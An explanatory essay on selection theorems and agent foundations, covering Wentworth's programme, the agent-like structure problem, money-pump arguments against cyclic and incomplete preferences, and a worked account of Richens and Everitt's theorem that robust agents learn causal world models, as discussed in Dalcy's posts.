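# Dalcy on selection theorems and the structure of agents

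## Wentworth's selection theorems programme and Dalcy's part in it

Selection theorems are mathematical results about what a system must be like if a process selected it for doing well. The process might be natural selection, the training of a neural network, or a market that drives unprofitable firms out of business. These processes select only on performance, but the systems that survive may still share internal structure, such as a model of their surroundings or a fixed set of goals. The purpose of a selection theorem is to establish what that shared structure is.

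John Wentworth, a researcher who posts on the discussion site LessWrong as johnswentworth, proposed the selection theorems programme in *Selection Theorems* (2021). Dalcy, a LessWrong writer, took up the programme in 2024. Dalcy's *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* (2024) gives the theorems' general form, which is that agents selected under criterion X have property Y. An agent, loosely, is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. X could be that the agent never accepts a sure loss, or that it performs well when its surroundings change. Dalcy's examples of Y include modularity, general-purpose search and world models. A world model, in Dalcy's strict sense, is a distinct part of a mind that represents the world and that the mind consults in its reasoning.

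### Type signatures and the existing theorems

In programming, a type signature describes what kind of data a function takes in and what kind it returns. Wentworth asks for the type signature of an agent, by which he means a description of its components, what passes between them and the world, and how that abstract picture relates to the underlying physical system, such as a brain or a set of network weights. One candidate, which he takes from the researcher Scott Garrabrant, is (A → B) → A, where A stands for actions and B for outcomes. The agent takes in a model (A → B) that predicts an outcome for each action, and returns an action.

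A single theorem need only supply part of the signature. Coherence arguments, the best-known results on Wentworth's list, are an example. They are meant to show that an agent which avoids certain losses must choose as if maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much it values each outcome. The components are then a utility function and a probability distribution, both defined over the outcomes of bets. The arguments establish very little about the physical system, since the agent need only act as though it had these components.

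The list also contains the Kelly criterion, a result about repeated betting. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a gambler can bet on it at even odds. Staking 20% of current wealth on heads every round gives the fastest long-run growth. Staking everything gives higher average wealth, but all of it is held by the tiny share of gamblers who have won every round, and the rest are broke. The theorem is an unusually pure case of selection because it identifies the gamblers who will still have money later, without involving any claim about what a gambler ought to want.

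Wentworth's other examples concern regulators, systems that keep some quantity under control. In his own "Gooder Regulator" theorem, a regulator must store what it has observed before it learns which task it faces. If the possible tasks are varied enough and storage is penalised, the regulator does best by storing something equivalent to a full set of updated probabilities about the system's state. This looks more like a world model, though the set-up already divides the regulator into parts and labels one of them the model.

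### The case for the programme

A good selection theorem would hold regardless of the selection mechanism. DragonGod, a LessWrong user who reviewed Wentworth's post, compares this to the computer science result that any algorithm that sorts n items by comparing pairs needs on the order of n log n comparisons in the worst case, on any hardware. A similarly general result about agents would still hold if people changed how they build AI.

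Wentworth has two main uses in mind for selection theorems. First, people who want to align an AI with human values do not know what kind of thing those values are, and the usual answer, a utility function, fits humans badly. Since evolution produced humans, a theorem about what evolution selects could supply a better answer. Second, researchers who worry that training might produce an unwanted agent inside a neural network do not know what such an agent would look like in the weights. Wentworth regards these two gaps in knowledge as the main bottlenecks in alignment.

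Charlie Steiner, a commenter, suggested that people could choose whichever model of human preferences suits their purpose. Wentworth answered that the system being modelled limits the choice. A single best estimate with an error margin is a convenient summary of a prediction, but it misleads if the prediction has two separate peaks. A utility function imposed on a mind that has none would mislead in the same way.

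Wentworth writes that the assumptions behind coherence arguments have major problems, and he blames these problems for the existing theorems' failure to describe humans. Financial markets illustrate one of the problems. They are the usual example of something nobody can reliably exploit, yet they do not behave like a single utility maximiser, because they have internal state that nobody can bet on. He argues that a committee with several utility functions is a better model of them.

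*What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021) starts from defects of this sort and sets out the theorems Wentworth hopes for. He wants goals that take the right inputs, because people care about things in their own picture of the world, many of which no bet could settle. He expects a theorem that evolved agents reason in "natural abstractions", summaries of a thing that keep the information relevant far away from it. He was most interested in internal structure, meaning whether selected systems have separate modules for goals, for search and for modelling the world.

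Wentworth proposes studying optima that are broad and robust. An optimum is broad if small changes to the system's parameters do little harm, and robust if small changes in the environment do little harm. Natural selection and gradient-based training both have trouble finding optima that are not broad. In simulations, systems evolve modules when their goals vary in a modular way, which suggests a link between such optima and structure, but Wentworth knew of no general theorem that explains this.

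He gives two arguments about breadth. The first is that a module with many private parameters and a narrow connection to the rest can change in many ways without affecting performance. The second is a calculation for a peak that depends on two parameters. He measures breadth near the peak by the determinant ab − c², where a and b measure how sharply performance falls along each parameter and c measures their interaction. He concludes that peaks are broadest when c is small, which would favour modules. But the formula implies the opposite, because a larger c makes the determinant smaller, and a smaller determinant means a larger region of nearly optimal settings. With a = b = 1, raising c from 0 to 0.8 enlarges that region by two thirds. The first argument does not depend on this calculation.

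### The agent-like structure problem

The agent-like structure problem is the question of whether systems that behave like agents must also be built like agents inside. On its page *Agent structure problem*, Altair's research group traces the question to a short post Garrabrant wrote in 2019. In 2022 Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, offered $5,000 for a theorem that would settle it, and Wentworth explained what would count as one in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022).

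Wentworth wants to prove that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching one as systems grow or optimisation gets stronger. By a search process he means a part that takes in a description of a problem, from a fairly broad range of problems, and returns a plan, rather than one that tries every action in turn. To count as a separate part, the search process must exchange essentially all its information with everything else through that description and plan.

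A behavioural theorem is only about a system's inputs and outputs, while a structural theorem is about the parts inside a system and how it uses them to produce its output. Wentworth's rule for judging entries is that "behavior equivalence gets no credit." He gives zero to the standard coherence theorems and to the Good Regulator theorem, an older result that he had tried to repair. The programme's best-known theorems therefore do not address the question he most wanted to answer, and Dalcy later made the same complaint about a newer theorem.

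The standard illustration of the gap is a giant lookup table that lists, for every sequence of observations a capable agent could receive, the action it would take next. A machine that finds the right row and performs the action will behave exactly like the agent, without predicting anything or searching for plans. With one yes-or-no observation per step, 300 steps require more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe.

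Size is therefore the obvious way to exclude tables, and Alfred Harwood works out how much is needed in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025). If a table holds N distinct entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, they take up at least N log₂ N bits even with the best possible compression. Slightly more than 500 correct answers are thus enough to show that a 10,000-bit program is not a pure table. Harwood cautions that the program might still compute some other function that agrees on the tested inputs, and that many real programs mix tables with calculation.

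Alex Altair, who leads the research group, turned the same idea into a general framework in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024). He takes a large class of candidate systems, which he calls policies to avoid assuming they are agents, and runs each of them in every environment of a varied class. The environments must vary because a simple trick can succeed throughout a narrow class. Following the left-hand wall, for example, solves every maze without loops. He then discards policies that perform too far below the ideal after t steps or whose descriptions are longer than n. The length limit removes the tables, but n must be large enough to include at least one real agent.

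Suppose that each policy π has a degree of agent structure struct(π) between 0 and 1, and let δ be the permitted shortfall in performance. Altair would like a function ε such that every surviving policy satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n),

with ε shrinking to zero as the run gets longer and the shortfall smaller. Nobody has defined struct. For that reason Altair declines to call the statement even a conjecture, and he allows that some policies may perform perfectly in the limit with no agent structure at all.

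Alex Flint, commenting on Wentworth's 2022 post, described a system that makes that possibility more concrete. It keeps one current plan. At each step it samples many possible models of the world, scores them against the evidence, and adjusts the plan slightly to do better under each model, giving more weight to models that score higher. In the long run it should reach the same plan as an agent that first works out its beliefs and then plans, yet it never stores a world model that represents its overall beliefs. Flint grants that it would generally need more computation than such an agent. A theorem might therefore have to assume that selection penalises wasted computation as well as length.

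### Objections to the programme

In an enthusiastic review, DragonGod objects that the word "agent" is too narrow. A language model trained only to predict text does not obviously have goals, and theorems restricted to agents could miss the systems that turn out to matter. DragonGod would replace agents with "artifacts", meaning any products of an optimisation process. Wentworth's questions already extend somewhat beyond agents, since they include whether a system has well-defined goals or a world model at all. Altair's framework goes further towards meeting the objection because it starts from arbitrary policies and treats agency as something to measure.

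Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said in the comments that he was more excited about studying particular routes to advanced AI than abstract models of agents. He also doubted that theorems would lead quickly to solutions. Wentworth answered that a theorem could establish what human values are and what an unwanted inner agent looks like, and that work on either problem stalls without that knowledge. Shah still rated the programme above other alignment research he had seen proposed. Their disagreement depends on whether realistic theorems are possible. About two years after the first post, Kwa wrote that he had seen little research on selection theorems and wondered whether they were too hard for the field as it stood. More research has appeared since, including *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), a paper at a conference on uncertainty in AI. It uses the name and derives that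 agents need belief-like memory to perform well without seeing the full state of their environment.

### Causal networks, interventions and regret

Most of Dalcy's work concerns one theorem from Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They proved that an agent that performs well under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The theorem's terms are easiest to learn from a small example. The one below adds numbers to Dalcy's case of a person who hears that it is raining and becomes more likely to take an umbrella.

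A causal Bayesian network is a graph of variables with arrows from causes to effects and a probability table for each variable given its causes. For example, an agent sees a weather forecast and decides whether to take an umbrella. Rain has an arrow to the forecast, the forecast has an arrow to the decision, and rain and the decision both have arrows to utility. It rains on 25% of days, and the forecast is right 80% of the time on both rainy and dry days. Utility is 10 on a dry day without the umbrella, 7 on any day with it, and 0 on a rainy day without it. The table for the decision is blank because the agent has to fill it in. A filled-in table is a policy, a rule for choosing given what the agent sees.

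With these utilities, the umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain exceeds 30%. A wet forecast raises the chance from 25% to 57%, and a dry forecast lowers it to 8%. Following the forecast is the best policy and gives an average utility of 8.45.

An intervention is an outside change to how a variable gets its value. A hard intervention fixes the value, as when a broken app shows "wet" every day. The forecast then gives no information about rain, so the chance of rain stays at 25% and the best choice is to leave the umbrella at home. Richens and Everitt also use local interventions, which pass a variable's value through a function, as when a bug swaps "wet" and "dry".

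Regret is how far an agent's expected utility falls short of the best attainable. Someone who always follows the forecast has the following regret.

| Intervention | Best policy | Best utility | Utility of following the forecast | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Follow the forecast | 8.45 | 8.45 | 0 |
| Rain every day | Always carry | 7.00 | 5.60 | 1.40 |
| Forecast always "wet" | Never carry | 7.50 | 7.00 | 0.50 |
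| Forecast reversed | Do the opposite | 8.45 | 6.05 | 2.40 |

In the theorem, the agent is a policy oracle, a function that takes an intervention σ and returns a policy. It has regret δ if, for every allowed σ, the expected utility of its policy is within δ of the best attainable. The stubborn forecast-follower has a regret of 2.4 over these four cases. An oracle with zero regret has to respond differently to a rigged forecast than to a change in the weather, so we can learn something from its choices about which variable causes which.

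### Dalcy's work in order

Dalcy's writing on selection theorems began with short notes in August and October 2024 on Dalcy's Shortform, a running page of brief posts on LessWrong. In the 2024 notes, Dalcy discusses the paper by Richens and Everitt and also money pumps, which are series of trades that are each acceptable to an agent but leave it with less than it could have kept.

Dalcy followed with two full posts on the paper in December, written during an agent foundations fellowship that Altair ran with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker. The illustrated summary of 14 December sets out the theorem and its weaknesses. *Proof Explained for "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* (2024), posted on 22 December, goes through the proof in detail. Dalcy wanted to find proof methods that would carry over to future selection theorems. The summary also announced a third post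 that would relax one of the theorem's main assumptions, but Dalcy's profile did not list it as of late October 2025.

In February 2025 Dalcy and Harwood took part in a dialogue from the same fellowship, which Daniel C led and published as *Towards building blocks of ontologies* (2025). They discussed how to find parts of a world model that someone could interpret without inspecting the rest of it. Relations between variables in a causal network are awkward to copy or reuse because the formalism does not treat them as objects in their own right. Dalcy's main suggestion was that a better formalism would make each relation an explicit variable that other parts of the model can use.

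By September 2025 Dalcy had turned to studying geometry, topology and representation theory from textbooks, and was regularly posting notes. Dalcy was still motivated by alignment theory, particularly the mathematics of stable forms. In one note from that month, Dalcy took a different approach to internal structure, using a toy model in which a symmetry in the training data makes many parameter settings equivalent. Dalcy thinks this helps explain why trained networks contain algorithms that mirror the structure of their data.

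The February dialogue was still the newest full post on Dalcy's profile in late October 2025. In June 2026, LessWrong's page of posts on *Selection Theorems* listed nothing by Dalcy from after December 2024.

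## Do money-pump arguments show that agents maximise utility?

Two of Dalcy's notes from August 2024 concern coherence arguments. These arguments start from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose preferences obey four axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. Philosophers then use money pumps to argue that it is irrational to break the axioms, and Dalcy's doubts are about these money pumps.

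### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. X ≻ Y means that the agent strictly prefers X to Y, and pX + (1 − p)Z is a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. The axioms are:

- Completeness: for any X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
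- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every Z and every p between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

An agent obeys all four if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average u.

To see where the numbers come from, suppose a diner likes onions best on a pizza, then pineapple, then mushrooms. Let u(onions) = 1 and u(mushrooms) = 0. The diner chooses between pineapple for certain and a lottery that gives onions with probability p and mushrooms otherwise. They take the lottery when p is close to 1 and the pineapple when p is close to 0. At some value of p in between, they are indifferent. If that value is 0.6, then u(pineapple) = 0.6.

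By Independence, a 60% chance of onions can replace pineapple in any lottery. A coin flip between pineapple and mushrooms is then as good as a 30% chance of onions, so the diner should trade it for a 40% chance. Every lottery over toppings reduces in this way to a single chance of onions, which is the lottery's expected utility. The utility function summarises the diner's choices and need not exist inside the diner.

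### Pumping a cycle

The theorem gives no reason to obey the axioms. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) offers a money pump for each of the first three and what he calls almost a money pump for Continuity. His main premise is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. He also assumes that rationality does not depend on luck, so preferences that would force an agent into such a loss in some possible situation are irrational even if the agent never meets an exploiter.

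Dalcy's example is a diner who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Suppose the diner has an onion pizza and $10, and would pay more than $1 to swap any pizza for one they prefer. A trader charges $1 per swap. The diner pays to swap onions for mushrooms, then mushrooms for pineapple, then pineapple for onions. They end up with the pizza they started with and $7.

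This diner is myopic, meaning they treat each choice as their last. Gustafsson and Dalcy both find this version unconvincing. If the diner does not know which trades are coming, the loss might be due to ignorance rather than their preferences.

A sophisticated agent knows every possible trade in advance and reasons backwards from the end. A sophisticated diner foresees that they would accept the third swap, so making the second would leave them with onions and $7. They prefer mushrooms and $9, so they make the first swap and refuse the second. They have paid a dollar for a pizza they like better than the original.

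A different sequence of offers works as a money pump against the sophisticated diner too. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz devised it in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. The version below uses the same pizzas and one-dollar fee. The diner starts with onions and $10, and accepting any offer ends the trading.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Foreseen result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
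| 1 | Onions, $9 | Pineapple, $9 | Accept |
| 2 | Pineapple, $9 | Mushrooms, $9 | Accept |
| 3 | Mushrooms, $9 | Onions, $10 | Accept |

The diner reasons backward from the last offer, in the bottom row of the table. They would buy mushrooms at the third offer, so they would buy pineapple at the second, and so they pay a dollar at the first to keep the onion pizza they already have.

Backward reasoning usually assumes that an agent would still choose rationally after making an irrational choice, which is doubtful. A minimally sophisticated agent relies on its own rationality only at points it can reach without an irrational choice. The pump also works on this agent. If the diner could reach the third offer rationally, they would buy mushrooms there. That would make it irrational to refuse pineapple at the second offer, so they cannot reach the third offer rationally. The same reasoning shows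 that they cannot reach the second offer rationally, so they have to accept the first. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) also avoid the doubtful assumption in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, which presents a pump for agents who care whether they know the odds of a bet.

### Dalcy's objection

On 16 August 2024 Dalcy posted a question about these arguments on LessWrong. An obvious defence for an agent that can see the whole tree of trades is to find an end point where it has not paid for nothing and stick to a plan for getting there. In the table, the diner would refuse all three offers and keep the onions and the $10. Following the plan means turning down mushrooms at the third offer despite preferring them, and Dalcy saw no reason why an agent should never do this.

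Gustafsson excludes the plan with Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational does not depend on parts of the tree that the agent can no longer reach. By the third offer, the diner can no longer lose a dollar by accepting the first, so avoiding that loss is no reason to refuse the mushrooms. Dalcy took the principle to mean that agents have no memory, and asked how arguments with such unrealistic assumptions could show that rational preferences have no cycles. Dalcy agreed that there is something intuitively wrong with cyclic preferences, but questioned whether the formalism captures it.

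Separability allows the agent to remember every earlier offer and use that knowledge to predict later ones, so "no memory" is not a fair description of what it requires. The past can also affect what an outcome is worth. Gustafsson discusses a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of two children gets a treat and then wants to abide by the result. Her preference is compatible with separability because a treat given fairly is a different outcome from one given unfairly. The principle only rules out treating a lost opportunity as a reason in itself. In comments on a similar proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gustafsson wrote that his objection was that the agent has no reason to care about an option that is gone, not that it has a poor memory. Dalcy's reading describes behaviour more accurately, since an agent that obeys separability will choose as if it had forgotten any lost opportunity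 that doesn't affect what lies ahead.

One of the two people who answered Dalcy's question agreed that the assumptions are unrealistic. They thought expected utility theory survives because nobody has produced a more complex theory that everyone accepts. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms cover single choices with no past or future. Extending them to sequences of choices would make each outcome the entire future that the agent can affect, which is more than any agent could know about the results of its actions.

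The other answer defended the arguments as a toy problem. It argued that preferences without cycles are much more useful than preferences with them for describing how a system achieves things in the world, and that adding memory to the example does not change this. A commenter objected that "achieving things in the world" was too loose. The arguments concern an agent that cares only about the state it ends up in, but people would also say that an agent is trying to achieve things if it cares about the whole course of events. The conclusion is much weaker for that kind of agent, because any behaviour maximises some utility function over complete histories.

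Philosophers call Dalcy's strategy resolute choice, and Gustafsson argues against six versions of it. In the simplest, the diner refuses the mushrooms while still preferring them. Gustafsson replies that the diner's preferences already include everything they care about, so they have no reason to choose against those preferences. Alternatively, the diner might stop preferring mushrooms after adopting the plan. Gustafsson counts that as a success for the argument, because the diner escaped only by giving up the cyclic preferences. A diner might also make it impossible to accept later offers, but that would be an extra option at the start, and the pump can be set in a situation without it.

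The diner might instead care about not having been exploited, and so prefer onions bought for a good reason to onions bought needlessly. Gustafsson answers that the diner can foresee giving up the onions later, so the chance to keep them for free is already lost at the first offer and shouldn't affect the choice. He adds that if outcomes could include any detail, no series of choices would count as irrational.

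These replies are persuasive if rationality means making the best choice at each moment, but less so if an agent can rationally follow a plan because of its outcome, as Dalcy's diner does. This disagreement matters little for selection theorems, because a market that bankrupts exploitable traders would not bankrupt the resolute diner, who finishes with $10. Gustafsson says explicitly that he does not aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. Even if his argument succeeds, it does not establish that selection for wealth leaves only agents without cyclic preferences.

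### The assumption of a resource

Three days earlier, on 13 August, Dalcy had written about another assumption behind the pumps. A souring of a prospect X, written X⁻, is just like X except that it is certainly worse in one respect that the agent cares about. An onion pizza with a one-dollar fee is a souring of a free one. A sweetening, X⁺, is certainly better in one such respect and otherwise the same. Gustafsson assumes a principle he calls Unidimensional Continuity of Preference:

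If X ≻ Y, then X has a souring X⁻ such that X ≻ X⁻ ≻ Y.

If the diner prefers onions to pineapple, for example, they must be willing to pay some fee, however small, to get onions instead. Without this principle, an agent with cyclic preferences could avoid every money pump by refusing to pay for anything.

Gustafsson also uses sourings to deal with violations of Transitivity that are not cycles. Suppose a diner prefers onions to pineapple and pineapple to mushrooms, but is indifferent between mushrooms and onions. With a small enough fee on the onions, the diner still prefers them to pineapple but now prefers mushrooms to them. These preferences form a cycle, which a trader can exploit as before.

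Dalcy argued that the principle in effect assumes a resource, something separate from the toppings that the agent always wants more of. This is because the principle implies that the diner would still prefer onions to pineapple after paying some fee. The diner also prefers free onions to onions with that fee, so there must be a loss that the diner minds less than the fee, and so on without end. Money is a natural example of such a resource because people want more of it and can divide it finely. If a preference is worth less than the smallest coin, Gustafsson lets the trader charge a coin with some probability instead.

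*Weird Things About Money*, a LessWrong post, contains the same observation, that money-pump arguments require "money" to exist and that it acts very much like utility. The principle is slightly weaker than assuming such money exists, because X⁻ could be worse in a different respect for each preference. A trader who wanted to take repeated payments in the same currency would need the stronger assumption.

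Dalcy knew of no money pump for the resource assumption. It is hard to see how there could be one, since a pump works by making the agent lose something it wants, and the assumption is needed to guarantee that there is something suitable to lose. Gustafsson instead supports the assumption with the intuition that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin.

### The dispute over incomplete preferences

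Separability matters even more for Completeness. AI safety researchers often write that theorems prove that agents must maximise expected utility or else risk pursuing dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley goes through the results these researchers cite and finds none that proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not involve dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem does, but it assumes Completeness and Transitivity.

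An agent with no strict preference between two options may be indifferent or have a preferential gap between them, and Thornley distinguishes the two cases by adding a dollar to one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot gets the extra dollar, whereas someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album because of a preferential gap may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Completeness rules out preferential gaps.

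The simplest pump for a gap begins with the egg. The agent can swap it for the album, and can then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but together they cost a dollar. Nothing forces the agent to make both swaps, however, so Gustafsson constructs a longer pump with four choices:

1. Take the egg minus $1, or go on.
2. Take the egg minus $2, or go on.
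3. Take the album, or go on.
4. Take the egg, or the album minus $1.

At the last choice, the agent might take either option. A cautious agent would therefore take the album at the third choice rather than risk getting it with a dollar less. At the second choice, it might take either the egg minus $2 or the album, since it has a gap between them. If it continues past the first choice, it risks losing $2 and has no prospect of getting anything it prefers to the egg minus $1. So it stops at the first choice and pays $1 for an egg it could have kept for free.

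Thornley blocks such pumps with a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one the agent has already turned down. An agent that refuses the egg minus $1 will then refuse the egg minus $2, and will finish with either the egg or the album at no cost. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it plans ahead, the policy never makes it choose against a strict preference. Suppose it turned down A to reach a choice between B and C, where B is worse than A and C is worse than B. Then C is also worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would have kept A.

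Dalcy's diner, by contrast, must refuse mushrooms while preferring them. Giving up separability therefore requires much less of an agent with preference gaps than of one with cyclic preferences. In his forum comments, Gustafsson calls this sort of policy resolute choice and objects that an agent has no reason, at the later choice, to rule out the inferior option. He adds that wanting to avoid pumps cannot by itself justify the policy, since an agent can also avoid them by having complete preferences. This may be a good objection to the claim that incomplete preferences are rational. But Thornley is asking what advanced AI systems will be like, and for that question it matters more that a system with gaps can protect itself without acting against its preferences. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports Thornley with a formal choice rule that keeps such agents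 from pursuing dominated strategies.

If Completeness fails, so does much of the case for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity, because Gustafsson's arguments for them rely on it. The 2026 argument about unknown odds also uses completeness and sourings, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. The question also matters for AI design, because in later work Thornley looks for ways to design agents that lack a preference about when people shut them down, and a preferential gap is one way to lack a preference.

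Wentworth and David Lorell give a different argument for Completeness in *Why Not Subagents?*. They begin with an agent that will not trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy, and they accept that it may not be exploitable. Wentworth had earlier described such systems as committees whose members can each veto a trade. He and Lorell now argue that the members could do better by making a bargain in advance.

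For example, suppose two offers are equally likely. One would give the first member 10 units of utility and take 1 from the second, and the other would do the reverse. Because each member has a veto, the committee would refuse both. If the members agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain 4.5. A committee that made every such bargain would end up behaving like a single utility maximiser. The post's alternative title for economists is "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences".

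The bargaining argument does not need an exploiter, but it assumes that the members already maximise utility and will keep their agreements. The committee that refuses both offers forgoes a gain but keeps everything it started with, so selection would remove it only if competitors that made the bargain gained enough to drive it out.

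## Does robust performance reveal a causal model of the world?

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent keeps its regret low under many interventions, an observer can reconstruct the causal network of its environment from the agent's choices. Their argument starts from the agent's success, whereas money-pump arguments start from losses that an agent avoids. Dalcy calls the result the causal good regulator theorem, after the older claim that a good controller of a system must contain a model of it.

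Dalcy's summary opens with the intuition behind the theorem. If an agent keeps getting good results however people interfere with its surroundings, its choices must reflect how the direct causes of its utility work. Otherwise, interfering with those causes would sometimes make it do badly. The same applies to the causes of those causes, and so on up the causal graph.

### The assumptions and the two theorems

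The agent is a policy oracle, which takes an intervention and returns a policy. The observer, called the questioner here, knows the utility function and the list of variables in the environment, but not the arrows between the variables or their probabilities. The questioner can ask the oracle for its policy under any permitted intervention.

Richens and Everitt choose the permitted interventions so that the questioner can describe them without knowing the graph. An intervention that gave a variable new causes might create a loop, and nobody could check for loops without the graph. Local interventions avoid this problem because they only apply a function to a variable's own value. The theorem also allows mixed interventions, which pick one of several local interventions at random with stated probabilities. These let the questioner give the environment any probability distribution. Dalcy considers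 this breadth a weakness because an agent that copes with all of these changes is less realistic.

There are two assumptions about the task:

- Unmediated decision: the agent's decision affects utility directly and does not change anything else that affects utility. Carrying an umbrella does not change the weather, so it qualifies. Driving a car does not, because it changes the traffic.
- Domain dependence: no single policy is best under every probability distribution over the environment.

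Dalcy finds domain dependence very reasonable, because without it an agent could use one policy everywhere and learn nothing. Dalcy calls the unmediated-decision assumption "pretty major".

In the exact theorem, the agent has zero regret. For almost all environments that satisfy the two assumptions, its policies determine the graph and the probabilities for every variable upstream of utility. The exceptions are numerical coincidences. For example, a variable might change how widely another one fluctuates but not its average. If only the average matters for utility, no decision will depend on the first variable.

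In the approximate theorem, the agent has regret of at most δ, and the questioner recovers approximate probabilities with errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. The questioner may miss arrows that represent weak effects but will not add false ones. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

### Finding a probability from a switch

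The proof relies on one trick, which a simpler problem about an umbrella illustrates. Taking the umbrella gains 3 if it rains and loses 1 if it is dry, compared with leaving it at home. The chance of rain is 0.3, but the questioner does not know this. The agent sees no forecast.

The questioner asks what the agent would do if someone left the weather alone with probability q and forced it to be dry otherwise. At q = 0 it is always dry, so the agent leaves the umbrella. At q = 1 the weather is untouched, and taking the umbrella has an average advantage of 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2. For values in between, the advantage is

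0.2q − (1 − q) = 1.2q − 1,

which is zero at q = 5/6. The agent leaves the umbrella below that value and takes it above. To locate the switch, the questioner can try many random values of q and count how often the agent leaves the umbrella.

The questioner can then calculate the chance of rain, p, without looking at the weather. Let A be the umbrella's advantage in the untouched world. At the switch, qA = 1 − q, so A = 1/q − 1 = 0.2. A also equals 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1, so p = (0.2 + 1)/4 = 0.3.

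In general, suppose the rival decision is better by B in the forced world. Then A = B(1/q − 1), and the questioner can calculate B from the utility function. Domain dependence guarantees that a suitable forced world exists, because no decision can be best in every state. Dalcy's proof post and the paper's worked case both swap the two ends of the range at one point in the prose, but their formulas put the world under investigation at q = 1.

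### Working up the graph

The questioner can now look for the causes of rain. Suppose air pressure is low on a quarter of days, and the chance of rain is 0.6 when pressure is low and 0.2 when it is high. The questioner repeats the procedure with the pressure fixed at each level. When it is high, the agent already leaves the umbrella behind, so the questioner mixes in forced rain instead of forced dry weather.

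| Pressure | Weather mixed in | Switch at q | Inferred chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Dry | 0.833 | 0.3 |
| Fixed at low | Dry | 0.417 | 0.6 |
| Fixed at high | Rain | 0.938 | 0.2 |

Fixing the pressure changes the chance of rain, so pressure is a cause of rain. The questioner would draw no arrow from a barometer's needle to rain, because fixing the needle would leave the chance of rain at 0.3. The chance of low pressure, x, satisfies 0.6x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.3, so x = 0.25.

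The full proof repeats this step by induction. The questioner starts with a direct cause of utility and moves up a path of arrows one variable at a time. At each step they already know the probability tables for the variables nearer to utility, and they fix every variable off the path. If the next variable has many values, a local intervention leaves one value alone and turns all the others into a single alternative, so the equation for the switch has only one unknown. To find a variable's causes, the questioner changes the other variables one at a time and checks whether the variable's probabilities change.

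Some variables, such as a weather forecast, affect utility only through the agent's decision. For each of these, the questioner lets the agent see only that variable.

Richens and Everitt find it surprising that this works, because the policies depend on how a single variable, utility, responds to interventions. Yet the policies are enough to identify every causal relation upstream of utility, including those between variables the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 simulated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and measured how its errors changed with the agent's regret.

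### Agents that make mistakes

In the umbrella problem, an agent with regret of up to 0.05 may choose wrongly whenever the two options differ by no more than 0.05 on average. The switch can then lie between 0.792 and 0.875, and the estimated chance of rain between 0.286 and 0.316. The questioner draws an arrow only when the possible ranges don't overlap, so they would miss a cause that raised the chance of rain from 0.30 to 0.31.

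Errors get larger further up the graph. With the same regret, the estimated chance of low pressure could be between about 0.17 and 0.34, when the true value is 0.25, because the calculation combines three uncertain estimates and divides by the difference that pressure makes to rain. The error still shrinks in proportion to regret, in line with the theorem, but an agent may have to be very close to optimal before its choices reveal much about remote causes.

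Dalcy thought that this part of the proof relied on three unstated conditions, but allowed that they might follow from the stated ones. One is that the agent does not randomise. An optimal agent has no reason to randomise because it almost never faces a tie, but a merely good agent might do so. This is a real gap, because the paper's algorithm counts the agent as leaving the umbrella only if it is certain to do so. Someone who takes the umbrella 1% of the time out of habit loses at most 0.01, but the algorithm would never count them as leaving it, so it would put the switch at zero. The questioner could fix this by recording the more likely decision, though that would double the permitted error.

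Another condition is that regret is low in every situation the agent might observe, not just on average. With an average regret of 0.05, an agent could still lose 0.5 every time it saw a warning that appears on 10% of days. Richens and Everitt state this condition, but their proof does not need it. Each situation contributes its regret times its probability to the average, so if the average is at most δ, each contribution is too. They loosen the condition to exactly this bound a few lines later.

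Dalcy's remaining condition is that the agent switches cleanly from one decision to the next, at points slightly shifted from the optimal ones. A near-optimal agent might go back and forth while the options are almost tied. With two options this does no harm, because the agent always leaves the umbrella when q is below 0.792 and always takes it when q is above 0.875, so the share of values at which it leaves the umbrella must lie between those figures. With more options, the algorithm also has to identify the decision that replaces the original one. An erratic agent might repeat its original decision when asked at the estimated switch, and the questioner would then have to try nearby values of q.

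### Hiding the agent's inputs

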